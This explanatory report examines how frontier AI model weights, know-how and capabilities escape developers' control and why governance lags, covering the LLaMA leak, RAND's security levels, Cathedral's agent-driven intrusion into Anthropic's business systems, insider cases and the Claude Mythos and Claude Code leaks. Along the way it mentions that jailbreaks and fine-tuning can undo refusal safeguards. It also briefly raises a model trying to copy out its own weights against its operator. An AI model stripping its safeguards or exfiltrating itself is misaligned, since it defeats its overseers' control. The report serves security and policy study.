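# Leaked AI capabilities and releases that outrun governance

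## How AI capabilities get out, and who is meant to govern them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build these models, and each decides who may use its models and on what terms. Those decisions hold only while the company controls the capability. It can lose that control when someone copies the model, accesses it without permission, trains another model on its answers, takes the method behind it, or works out that method independently. A model may also be writing code and handling company data before its developer, its customers or any government has settled how to supervise it.

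### Weights, copies and API access

A general-purpose model can write text, answer questions and produce computer code without being built specifically for any of those tasks. It is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength. During training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers over billions or trillions of examples until the network's outputs fit the developer's objective. The final numbers are the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

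AI model weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who obtains the finished weights avoids that cost. According to RAND, they then need only the computing power to run the model and its architecture (the layout of the network), which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND estimated the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but this is a running cost, and a file that takes up terabytes will not run on a home computer.

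Most customers never hold a model's weights. They use an app or send requests through an API (application programming interface) to a model that stays on the provider's servers. OpenAI said in October 2023 that this arrangement keeps the weights and source code under its control, in a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. API access also lets the provider put safeguards around the model. These include refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, as well as filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and rules on who gets an account. Users do get past these safeguards with inputs called jailbreaks. With a hosted model, the provider can at least look for patterns of jailbreaking, close the account and fix the weakness for every user at once.

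Refusal training is the only one of these safeguards that sits in the weights. The filters, monitoring and account rules run on the provider's machines, so they don't apply to a copy of the model running elsewhere. Refusal training is copied with the weights, but Bengio and colleagues report that further training on harmful examples can undo it. Some developers nevertheless publish their weights for anyone to download, and models released this way are called open-weight models. Small research groups can study and adapt them, speakers of minority languages can tune them to their own languages, and a hospital or law firm can run them without sending sensitive data to someone else's server.

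### Five routes out of a developer's hands

Anyone who obtains a copy of a model's weights has the whole model and can run or modify it. The developer cannot get it back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove copies, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it or post it elsewhere. A developer that plans to publish its weights can prepare for this, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that such filtering resists later tampering ten times better than defences added after training, though it may reduce some useful abilities. A developer whose weights are stolen may not have prepared in this way. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, whereas RAND had already counted at least one irreversible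 leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Both can be true because a leak can also start with someone who received the files with permission.

Someone who gains unauthorised access to a hosted model, for example through a stolen password or a contractor's account, can use the model but does not have a copy of it. The access ends when the developer finds it and shuts it off. Until then, every request still passes through the provider's servers, so the filters and monitoring there continue to work. However, a trusted tester's account may have looser limits than a public one, and an intruder using that account gets the same looser limits. The developer also cannot take back what the model has already produced, such as working code, a list of software flaws or a large store of answers.

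A store of a model's answers can be used for distillation, which means training one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher") so that it acquires some of the teacher's abilities. The distiller may be a paying customer who has no need to break in anywhere. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers have tuned highly capable models in this way with as few as 1,000 examples. They also note that distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself push beyond the best models. It can, however, spread abilities faster, even those of closed models. The developer can block the accounts that collected the answers, but it cannot control the student, which now belongs to the distiller. The student's safeguards depend on its new owner and on whether the copied answers happened to include refusals.

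Know-how leaks more easily than any file. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, studied the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper, drawing on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. This knowledge is held in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak in a conversation at a party, and the leak can't be undone because the listener can't be made to forget. The idea also comes without safeguards, since there is no model yet for them to protect.

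A thief can also use stolen model weights immediately, but they are one model and it ages, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its further training. Someone who stole that method before it was published would have had no model to run, but would have had an advantage that compounded with each generation of models. That advantage depends on having chips, data and skilled engineers. A thief without them can still sell the idea to someone who has them, or use it to close one particular gap. The method may also lose its value within weeks if others discover it independently.

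Other developers often reproduce a capability independently, and this is the route over which the original developer has the least influence. Because the other party builds its own model of comparable ability rather than taking one, the original developer has nothing to withdraw, and the new model has only the safeguards its builder chooses to add. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once somebody has demonstrated it, as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. A growing number of actors then find the capability worth the price, even if policy doesn't change. In his model, export controls and limits on cloud computing raise that price, which delays the capability's spread but doesn't guarantee permanent containment. He would use the delay to guard the other inputs needed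 to turn a capability into a harm.

Sytsma's economic framework is stylised and does not measure how fast any particular capability spreads, but some measurements support its central assumption. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research finding that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms alone halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, the same result takes one eighth of the computing power two years later. Individual success stories should be treated more cautiously. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of its V3 model, but that figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Reproduction had become cheaper but was still beyond most developers' means. The open-weight lag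 is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model, one whose weights are published, matching it.

### Information about a capability

News reports often use "leak" both for a capability and for information about one. Readers of the leaked announcement of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026, for example, learned about the model but gained no way to run it. A practical test is to ask what the recipient can do the day after the leak that was impossible the day before. Copied weights give the recipient whatever the model can do, while an announcement or a table of test results usually adds very little. Developers publish much of the same information themselves in a system card, the report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks.

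Information can still help a competitor. Some techniques are visible from outside, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say others could easily notice and reverse-engineer the idea of reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before answering). Rivals who learn that something works also learn where to spend their money. A document that sets out a training recipe helps them more and counts as leaked know-how, so the contents of a leaked document matter much more than the fact that it leaked.

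### Who can act, and at which stage

Three kinds of organisation govern a model. The developer builds it, the customer deploys it in its own work or products, and the state sets rules for both. What each can do depends on how widely the model is available. Internal deployment usually follows training and is the developer's own use of the model, including testing, before or without public release. A restricted release gives the model to selected organisations before, or instead of, the public. General release opens it to everyone, through an API or as downloadable weights. A developer may skip a stage or keep a model internal permanently.

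| Stage | Developer | Customer | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Filters data, adds refusal training, guards the weights | No role | Can restrict access to chips and computing power |
| Internal deployment | Tests for dangerous abilities, limits and monitors staff use | No role | Can require disclosure and protect whistleblowers |
| Restricted release | Vets recipients, watches use, can end access | Chooses tasks, data and permissions, reports faults | Can test the model, if law or agreement gives it access |
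| General release through an API | Filters, monitors, closes accounts, updates or withdraws the model | Decides whether to adopt, sets permissions and human approval | Can require incident reports or order the provider to stop |
| General release of weights | Can publish a safer version, which nobody has to install | Runs the model and must supply the safeguards | Can act against hosting sites and users, cannot recall copies |

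Only the developer directly controls the model from the start, and much of what it does with that control follows its own safety framework, a published policy that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Outsiders can check little of this. Bengio and colleagues found that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, test and protect most advanced models, and least of all about models in internal use.

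Customers get involved late and rely mainly on what the developer tells them. Their decisions matter most when the product is an agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, a terminal or company software. The developer can train an agent to be careful, but the customer decides whether it may read the payroll or delete files without a person's approval. A customer that downloads an open-weight model also takes on the provider's job and inherits any flaws in the model.

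States have the widest formal powers. Bengio and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to share information about risks in some cases, but that most risk management remains voluntary. In the United States, government testing was also to be voluntary under unpublished rules that the Trump administration discussed with AI companies in August 2026, as Pardesi and Dey (2026) reported in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Officials told developers that the planned rules would not cover open-weight models. This exempts the models for which testing before release is most useful, because nobody can reverse their release. The exemption can be defended on the ground that open-weight models are, on average, less capable than closed ones.

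### Why control tends to come late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society could easily change it but does not know what harm it will do. Later, as Collingridge put it in a passage quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the car, whose design and use were easy to change in 1908, when it was impossible to foresee the air pollution. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the early ignorance to the way a technology's effects appear only once people deploy it and scale it up. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* disputes that this is a true dilemma, and it is a strict one only if there is no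 useful period in which society knows enough about the harm and can still easily change the technology. A restricted release is an attempt to create such a period, with enough users to reveal problems but few enough for the developer to turn back. With an API model, the developer can turn back even later, though this disrupts everyone who has built on it. Developers cannot recall weights that have been published or stolen. Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's side of this an "evidence dilemma", because early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

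The "pacing problem" in technology law is that technologies change ever faster while legislatures deadlock, agencies rarely revise their rules and courts take years. As a result, some activities fall under outdated law and others under none. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) connects this with the Collingridge dilemma and identifies a political cause, a government increasingly unable to adapt. The two problems are separate, since a legislature could act quickly and still not know what to prohibit. AI is hard for any legislature to keep up with. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combine the growth in computing power for training frontier models, about fivefold a year, with the gains from better algorithms, and estimate that effective computing power grows more than tenfold a year. If that rate held and a law took two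 years to pass, the newest models would by then have been trained with over a hundred times the effective computing power of those its drafters had studied. Slowness does not explain every gap, though, since the United States chose to exempt open-weight models and a faster government could have made the same choice.

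## Model weights: the LLaMA leak of 2023 and how well weights are guarded now

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Meta's researchers reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most tests. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights, but Meta offered LLaMA's to researchers at universities, public bodies, civil-society groups and industrial laboratories. Researchers had to apply for access and accept a non-commercial licence.

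On 3 March, a week after the announcement, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a public download link for the files. Nobody has publicly established where that user got them. Meta was sending complete copies to approved applicants, so the files most likely came from one of those applicants or someone they shared them with, which would not have required breaking into Meta's systems. Meta acknowledged to reporters that some people had tried to bypass the approval process, but it stood by its approach to releasing the model.

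The link led to a torrent. BitTorrent software cuts a file into pieces, and everyone who downloads the pieces also passes them on to others, so there is no central server to shut down and a popular file becomes easier to get. GitHub removed a widely used download script after Meta complained, but the weights stayed in circulation and Meta could not disable them. The licence still had some effect on businesses, because Meta could easily have sued a company that sold a product built on leaked weights, but an anonymous hobbyist had much less to fear.

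On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. It stored each parameter in about 4 bits instead of 16, which cut the smallest model from roughly 13 gigabytes to 4 but made it somewhat less accurate. Within days somebody ran the same model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, though it needed about ten seconds for each token. On 13 March researchers at Stanford announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA trained on answers from an OpenAI model. Some of this work would have happened without the leak, since Meta was already approving researchers, but the leak made the model available to everyone else, including people whose applications Meta would have refused.

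In June 2023 two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have foreseen unauthorised distribution and asked how it had assessed the risks before the release. They also complained that LLaMA would write a message in which a fraudster poses as someone's child and asks for money, a request that ChatGPT refused. LLaMA was a base model, trained to continue text, and Meta had not given it the refusal training that a public chatbot receives. The leak had little to do with this difference, since approved researchers had received the same model.

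Meta then made the leaked files largely irrelevant by releasing a better model that people could get legally. On 18 July 2023 it published the weights of Llama 2 for research and most commercial uses, requiring special permission only from companies with more than 700 million monthly users. It continued to publish weights in the following years. A developer that sells access to a closed model could not recover from a leak in this way, because publishing the weights would give away its main product.

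### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report contains the most widely used scale for weight security. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the type of attacker a developer's defences should be able to stop, and it describes each type by the people, time and money behind an operation.

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop | Upper end of such an operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
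| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-level institutions in their standard operations | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable of these institutions in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

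The attacker's budget rises tenfold or a hundredfold from one level to the next, so a company that has nearly reached SL3 may still be a long way from SL4. No level guarantees security, and the definitions require less confidence at the top. According to the definitions quoted in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of models inside AI companies, an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading institutions. An SL5 system only has to be one that somebody could plausibly claim would stop most top-priority operations.

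SL5, the highest security level, would require an AI company to work more like an intelligence agency. The proposed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) refers to US government rules for facilities that hold classified intelligence, for shielded rooms, and for equipment whose stray electronic signals could reveal information. Few technology companies have run their main product from such a facility.

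### What developers claim and what assessors say

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale loosely in its safety framework. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), DeepMind recommends security "generally aligned" with SL2 for a model that could give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its reason is that defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, so a leak could be highly damaging. That is a strong argument for protection, yet SL2 is meant to protect only against individual hackers with modest resources. For models that could automate AI research, DeepMind recommends SL4, but only if the whole frontier industry adopts it. DeepMind says it follows RAND's goals and principles, not the specific measures in RAND's report. Outsiders therefore cannot use RAND's list of measures to judge whether DeepMind has met its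 own recommendation.

Anthropic has been more open about the limits of its protection. In an August 2026 risk report, it treated sophisticated insiders and state attackers who exploit software flaws that nobody else knows about as "out of scope" for its current safeguards (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic said that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that no other frontier developer met the necessary standard either. By then it had been selling such models for more than a year.

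OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra security during development for any model that has reached, or that the company expects to reach, its highest risk category. *Closing the AI Security Gap* credits OpenAI with accepting that a model may need this protection before release, but criticises the framework because its measures and timetable are vague or missing. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some other developers have made no public commitments on security.

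Independent assessments place the leading companies at about SL3 or lower. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* said that no company met SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, rated the industry's protection as broadly equivalent to SL3. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the two companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3, as quoted by Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

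The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people for the ratings, and Reuters could not verify its report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems, as Faisal reports. An outside assessor could easily miss a control that the company keeps quiet, so Anthropic may meet SL3 rather than fall just short of it. The objection has less bearing on the more important finding, that a capable state could probably steal the weights, because Anthropic's own August report excludes the most sophisticated state attackers from those its safeguards can stop.

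If the estimates from 2025 and 2026 are roughly right, protection improved little while the models became much more useful to a thief. Two days before the Financial Times story, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. In a joint statement, US officials added that the danger was not immediate or widespread. Still, an adversary that stole a model capable of such discoveries might be able to repeat them.

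The most dangerous model to lose may be one that no customer has used. *Closing the AI Security Gap* explains that AI companies keep "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual safeguards, for testing and research, and train other models to behave badly so that they can study them. A thief could use a helpful-only model without first having to remove refusal training, as they would with the public version. The essay proposes protecting these internal models first, against attackers at RAND's fourth level or above. This would cost less than moving a whole company to SL4 and would let the company test the stricter controls on a small group of staff, but it would not protect the widely used public models.

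### Why the companies have not reached a higher level

Stronger security would slow the companies down. According to Rosen, they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control over their suppliers and restrict what employees can reach, all of which could delay work on new models. Researchers at an AI company constantly run experiments on large models, and each extra approval takes time. If only one company accepts these delays, it may fall behind its rivals. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*.

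Anne Neuberger, who used to lead intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, thinks the companies could do much more and the law should require it. The European Union's AI Act already obliges developers of the most capable models to protect them against theft. Rosen puts more weight on what governments would have to contribute, including classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. The two positions are compatible, because a company can restrict its employees' access to weights on its own but can hardly prepare for a foreign intelligence operation that only its government knows about.

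For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society which work on AI security mattered most. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first. Hardware that protects model weights even while the model is running ranked fourth, and a tamper-resistant module to hold the weights ranked eighth. Deterrence could help even against a state that can defeat such protections, if the victim notices the theft and can work out who did it. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that the company could profit from some of the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers examine the paper with that conflict in mind.

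### Limits on outgoing data

Because a frontier model's weights are so large, limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them makes copying them over the network slow. This gives the developer's security team more time to notice a theft. Anthropic described such limits in a February 2026 risk report.

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, fill one terabyte. Copying them at 100 megabytes a second takes about 2.8 hours, so an intruder could start after the staff had gone home and finish before midnight. At 1 megabyte a second, the copy takes about 11.6 days, and the intruder has to remain unnoticed throughout.

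A limit like this need not slow down service to customers, because at roughly four bytes per token, 1 megabyte a second is enough for about 250,000 tokens of answers every second. But it protects smaller models less. The largest LLaMA, stored in two bytes per parameter, came to about 130 gigabytes, which would take 36 hours to copy at 1 megabyte a second. The 4-gigabyte version that hobbyists ran on their laptops would take little more than an hour.

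Limiting connection speed only delays theft, and the delay is useless if nobody is watching. It also doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out of the building on a storage device. Developers have to move weights between data centres, so they need a way to permit large transfers, and the people who can approve these become as important as the limit itself. How a company enforces the limit also matters. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware, whereas Anthropic enforces its limit at the network level, which the essay counts as progress towards SL4.

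A speed limit also does little to protect valuable information that is small, such as a description of a training method, which may fit on a page. A large collection of a model's answers passes through the same connection as any other customer's traffic. The limit does not affect someone who uses a hosted model without permission, because the weights never move. It would not have prevented the LLaMA leak, because Meta was sending out the files deliberately.

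### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

On 26 October 2026 the Washington Post reported that Cathedral, a security start-up, had got into Anthropic's internal business systems. Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had founded Cathedral only months earlier. It carried out the test under an Anthropic programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses in its systems. Cathedral used AI agents, which by its account needed less than 12 hours to find ways in.

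The agents entered through software that other companies had supplied to Anthropic for sales, human resources, IT and administration. According to Cathedral's draft report, as described in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), they reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral reported its findings to Anthropic in early October and notified the software suppliers, whose names remain confidential.

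Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, human-resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said that Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations, Claude's answers, source code or model weights. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post's story adds that Anthropic took the affected services offline until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws, and that it found no sign that anyone else had exploited them.

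The whole exercise took longer than the reported 12 hours. Anthropic says that Cathedral spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the suppliers' products. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* says instead that human researchers tried for several days without success and then deployed the agents. In both accounts, Anthropic's own software appears to have withstood the first attempts. A few days is still well within the time that RAND allows a small criminal group.

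Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had followed normal security research practice by keeping its access to data to a minimum. Nobody independent has settled the dispute. If Cathedral did leave out some of its activity, the complaint would be serious, because Anthropic would have had to reconstruct from its own records what the agents had seen, but the flaws would still be real.

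Cathedral had a commercial interest in a dramatic result. It sells cybersecurity services to the US government and had recently signed contracts with at least three federal agencies. Its board includes the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Shaun Maguire, who had both supported Trump and DOGE. Investors valued Cathedral at $1.4 billion. TechRadar mistakenly gave that figure as Anthropic's valuation, but Inc. Russia and 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic* both attribute it to Cathedral, and Anthropic had been worth $380 billion in February 2026. Anthropic had a reason to play the incident down because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

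An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration said that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could do this, China might not be far behind. The official was not a neutral judge, because the administration was working with Cathedral on simulations of AI-related attacks. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He thought that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, although he described connections to third-party software as a problem for the whole industry.

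None of this shows that Cathedral could have reached the weights. A well-designed company keeps them separate from its sales and personnel systems, and Anthropic's statement suggests that this separation held. But the intrusion shows that a thief could learn a lot without the weights. Messages and meeting transcripts can contain know-how that helps a rival train its own models, and salary details could help someone decide which employee to approach with a bribe or a job offer.

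### Insiders and the questions from Congress

An employee with legitimate access is already past many of the defences that an outside attacker would have to overcome. RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, but Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of its safeguards, which may help explain why Rosen does not consider the company fully at SL3.

In October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who worked as an engineer at OpenAI, and prosecutors charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges that he also used an internal AI tool to look for documents on executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for a new AI company. The alleged spying is unproven and concerns conversations and travel plans. Nobody has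 accused Alfozan of copying a model.

Former employees were not surprised by the news, according to The Indian Express. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described internal warnings that began before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. They said that anyone with access to the company's code could also see the technical details behind many of its projects. After meetings with management, some staff believed that it cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed the programme was working. In August, two months before the arrest, it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to a person who described a recent change in its approach to security. The size of that move suggests that the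 company thought its security needed a lot of work.

Two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, had already asked about insiders in letters on Chinese espionage, sent on 29 April 2026 to the heads of nine companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. The text published in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) compares stealing weights to stealing a finished product, rather than a blueprint from which the thief would still have to build. The deadline for written answers is 26 May in that text but 20 May in Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*.

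The senators asked how many people had direct or indirect privileged access to the weights and how that number had changed. They also asked whether each company believed it could protect its weights from Chinese attackers, and whether it would tell the government if it suspected a theft. Another question was about a model trying to copy out its own weights or otherwise acting against its operator's intentions in a way that threatened national security. The letters lacked the force of a subpoena. Anthropic's August risk report nevertheless gave a public answer to the central question, stating that the company's safeguards were not yet sufficient against the most sophisticated attackers.

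The senators asked each company how many Chinese nationals it employed, how many had privileged access, and which jobs were closed to them. They had some grounds for concern about China. In their letter, they cited the conviction earlier in 2026 of a Chinese national who had stolen proprietary AI information from Google, his former employer. They also cited an April 2025 report that Chinese authorities put pressure on Chinese citizens and ethnic Chinese people abroad who work on frontier AI, especially those with family or money in China.

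Nationality is still a crude way to identify employees who will steal. Most of the people it singles out have done nothing wrong, and some may be victims of the pressure that the senators describe. It would also have missed the alleged spying at OpenAI, which involved Saudi Arabia. Limiting how many people can copy the weights works against any insider, whatever their nationality or motive. Gekker and colleagues recommend that governments and companies also adapt personnel vetting for jobs that involve sensitive AI systems.

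### The record on theft

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues had found no publicly confirmed theft of weights, and the main security incidents reported in 2026 did not clearly change that. In April, unauthorised people used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through access the company had given a contractor, but they did not obtain a copy of the model. Anthropic also accidentally exposed source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, which is separate from the weights of the models behind it. The Google case concerned proprietary information, and Cathedral reached business records and messages. The December Financial Times report described how vulnerable the companies were but did not allege that anyone had taken a model.

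LLaMA stays off the list because it appears to have leaked from people who were allowed to have it. The same happened on a smaller scale in January 2024, when an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked an older model that the customer had received for early access. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak. In both cases the developer had handed over the files and could no longer control who copied them.

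The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. A state that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet and run it on its own computers. The developer might never notice the theft, and if it did, publicity could damage its business. For example, an intruder broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and the public learned of it only through press reports the following year. The senators' question about notifying the government addresses part of this problem, but a company can report only the thefts it detects.

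## Claude Mythos: a leaked announcement and unauthorised use in 2026

Claude Mythos is a family of frontier models that Anthropic considers too good at hacking to offer to the public without restrictions. By March 2026 the company had finished training the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, and was preparing to introduce it to selected organisations. The public learned about the model before that introduction, through a mistake on Anthropic's website.

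### The draft announcement

On 26 March 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search without logging in. The store held images, documents and posts for the company's website. The company's publishing software made every uploaded file public unless somebody changed a setting, and Anthropic had apparently forgotten to do so for some documents (Nolan, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, 2026). Anthropic closed the store on the day Fortune contacted it and blamed "human error" in setting up the software.

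Many of the files were old banners and logos. The rest included plans for a private retreat for European chief executives, an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave, and a draft blog post announcing Claude Mythos, which Nolan described in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026). In the draft, Anthropic called Mythos the most powerful model it had developed, larger and more expensive than its Opus models. It described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and expected a wave of models that could exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic planned to give early access to organisations that could use the model to strengthen their own software.

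After questions from Fortune, Anthropic confirmed that a small group of customers was already testing the model. Reading the draft did not enable anyone to run Mythos, and competitors would have learned most of the draft's contents from Anthropic's official announcement twelve days later. Fortune's articles mention no training methods. But anyone interested in hacking could learn from the leak that a model worth looking for existed and that people outside Anthropic had access to it. Nolan adds that AI coding tools make such mistakes riskier, because they can search a public data store for interesting files much faster than a person can.

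### The Claude Code source

Five days later, on 31 March, the security researcher Chaofan Shou discovered that Anthropic had accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, an agent that lets a Claude model edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic had scrambled the code before distributing it, as software companies usually do to keep their code private. But version 2.1.88 also contained a source map, a file that translates the scrambled code back into readable form. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the leak contained nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code.

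Anthropic withdrew the version too late to stop the code spreading. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), people had copied it to several public repositories within hours. *Inside Claude Code* puts the number of copies at more than 40,000. The leak was the tool's second of source code in a year, according to the headline of NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code*. Anthropic called it a packaging error, "not a security breach", and said that it had exposed no customer data or passwords. That description is fair, since no intruder was involved, but the recipients could do the same things with the code as if it had been stolen.

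This leak gave competitors more than the draft announcement had. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it exposed the agent's architecture, its connections to other tools and its logic for carrying out tasks. Engineers also found signs of unannounced features. A rival could study the code and borrow ideas for its own coding agent, so the code counts as leaked know-how, but the leak did not give anyone access to Mythos.

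### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners: the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom; the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

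Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups working on open-source software security. Participants would otherwise pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. That is five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*.

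The programme was meant to give defenders a head start. A model that finds flaws in software is equally useful to the people who maintain the software and to those who want to attack it. If both get the model on the same day, attackers have an advantage, because they can attack at any point before the maintainers have confirmed the flaw, written a fix and persuaded users to install it.

A head start of a few weeks would have been too short to repair many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. On launch day, by Anthropic's own count, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing its details, so it could have kept the details of a flaw reported on 7 April confidential until 20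 August.

By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. That month Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5, a public version with additional safeguards, but it continued to limit later Mythos models to vetted organisations, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows.

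### The comparison with GPT-2

Many commentators compared the decision with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it worried that people would use the model to produce convincing fake text. It published larger and larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. IEEE Spectrum reports that some critics accused OpenAI of promoting itself.

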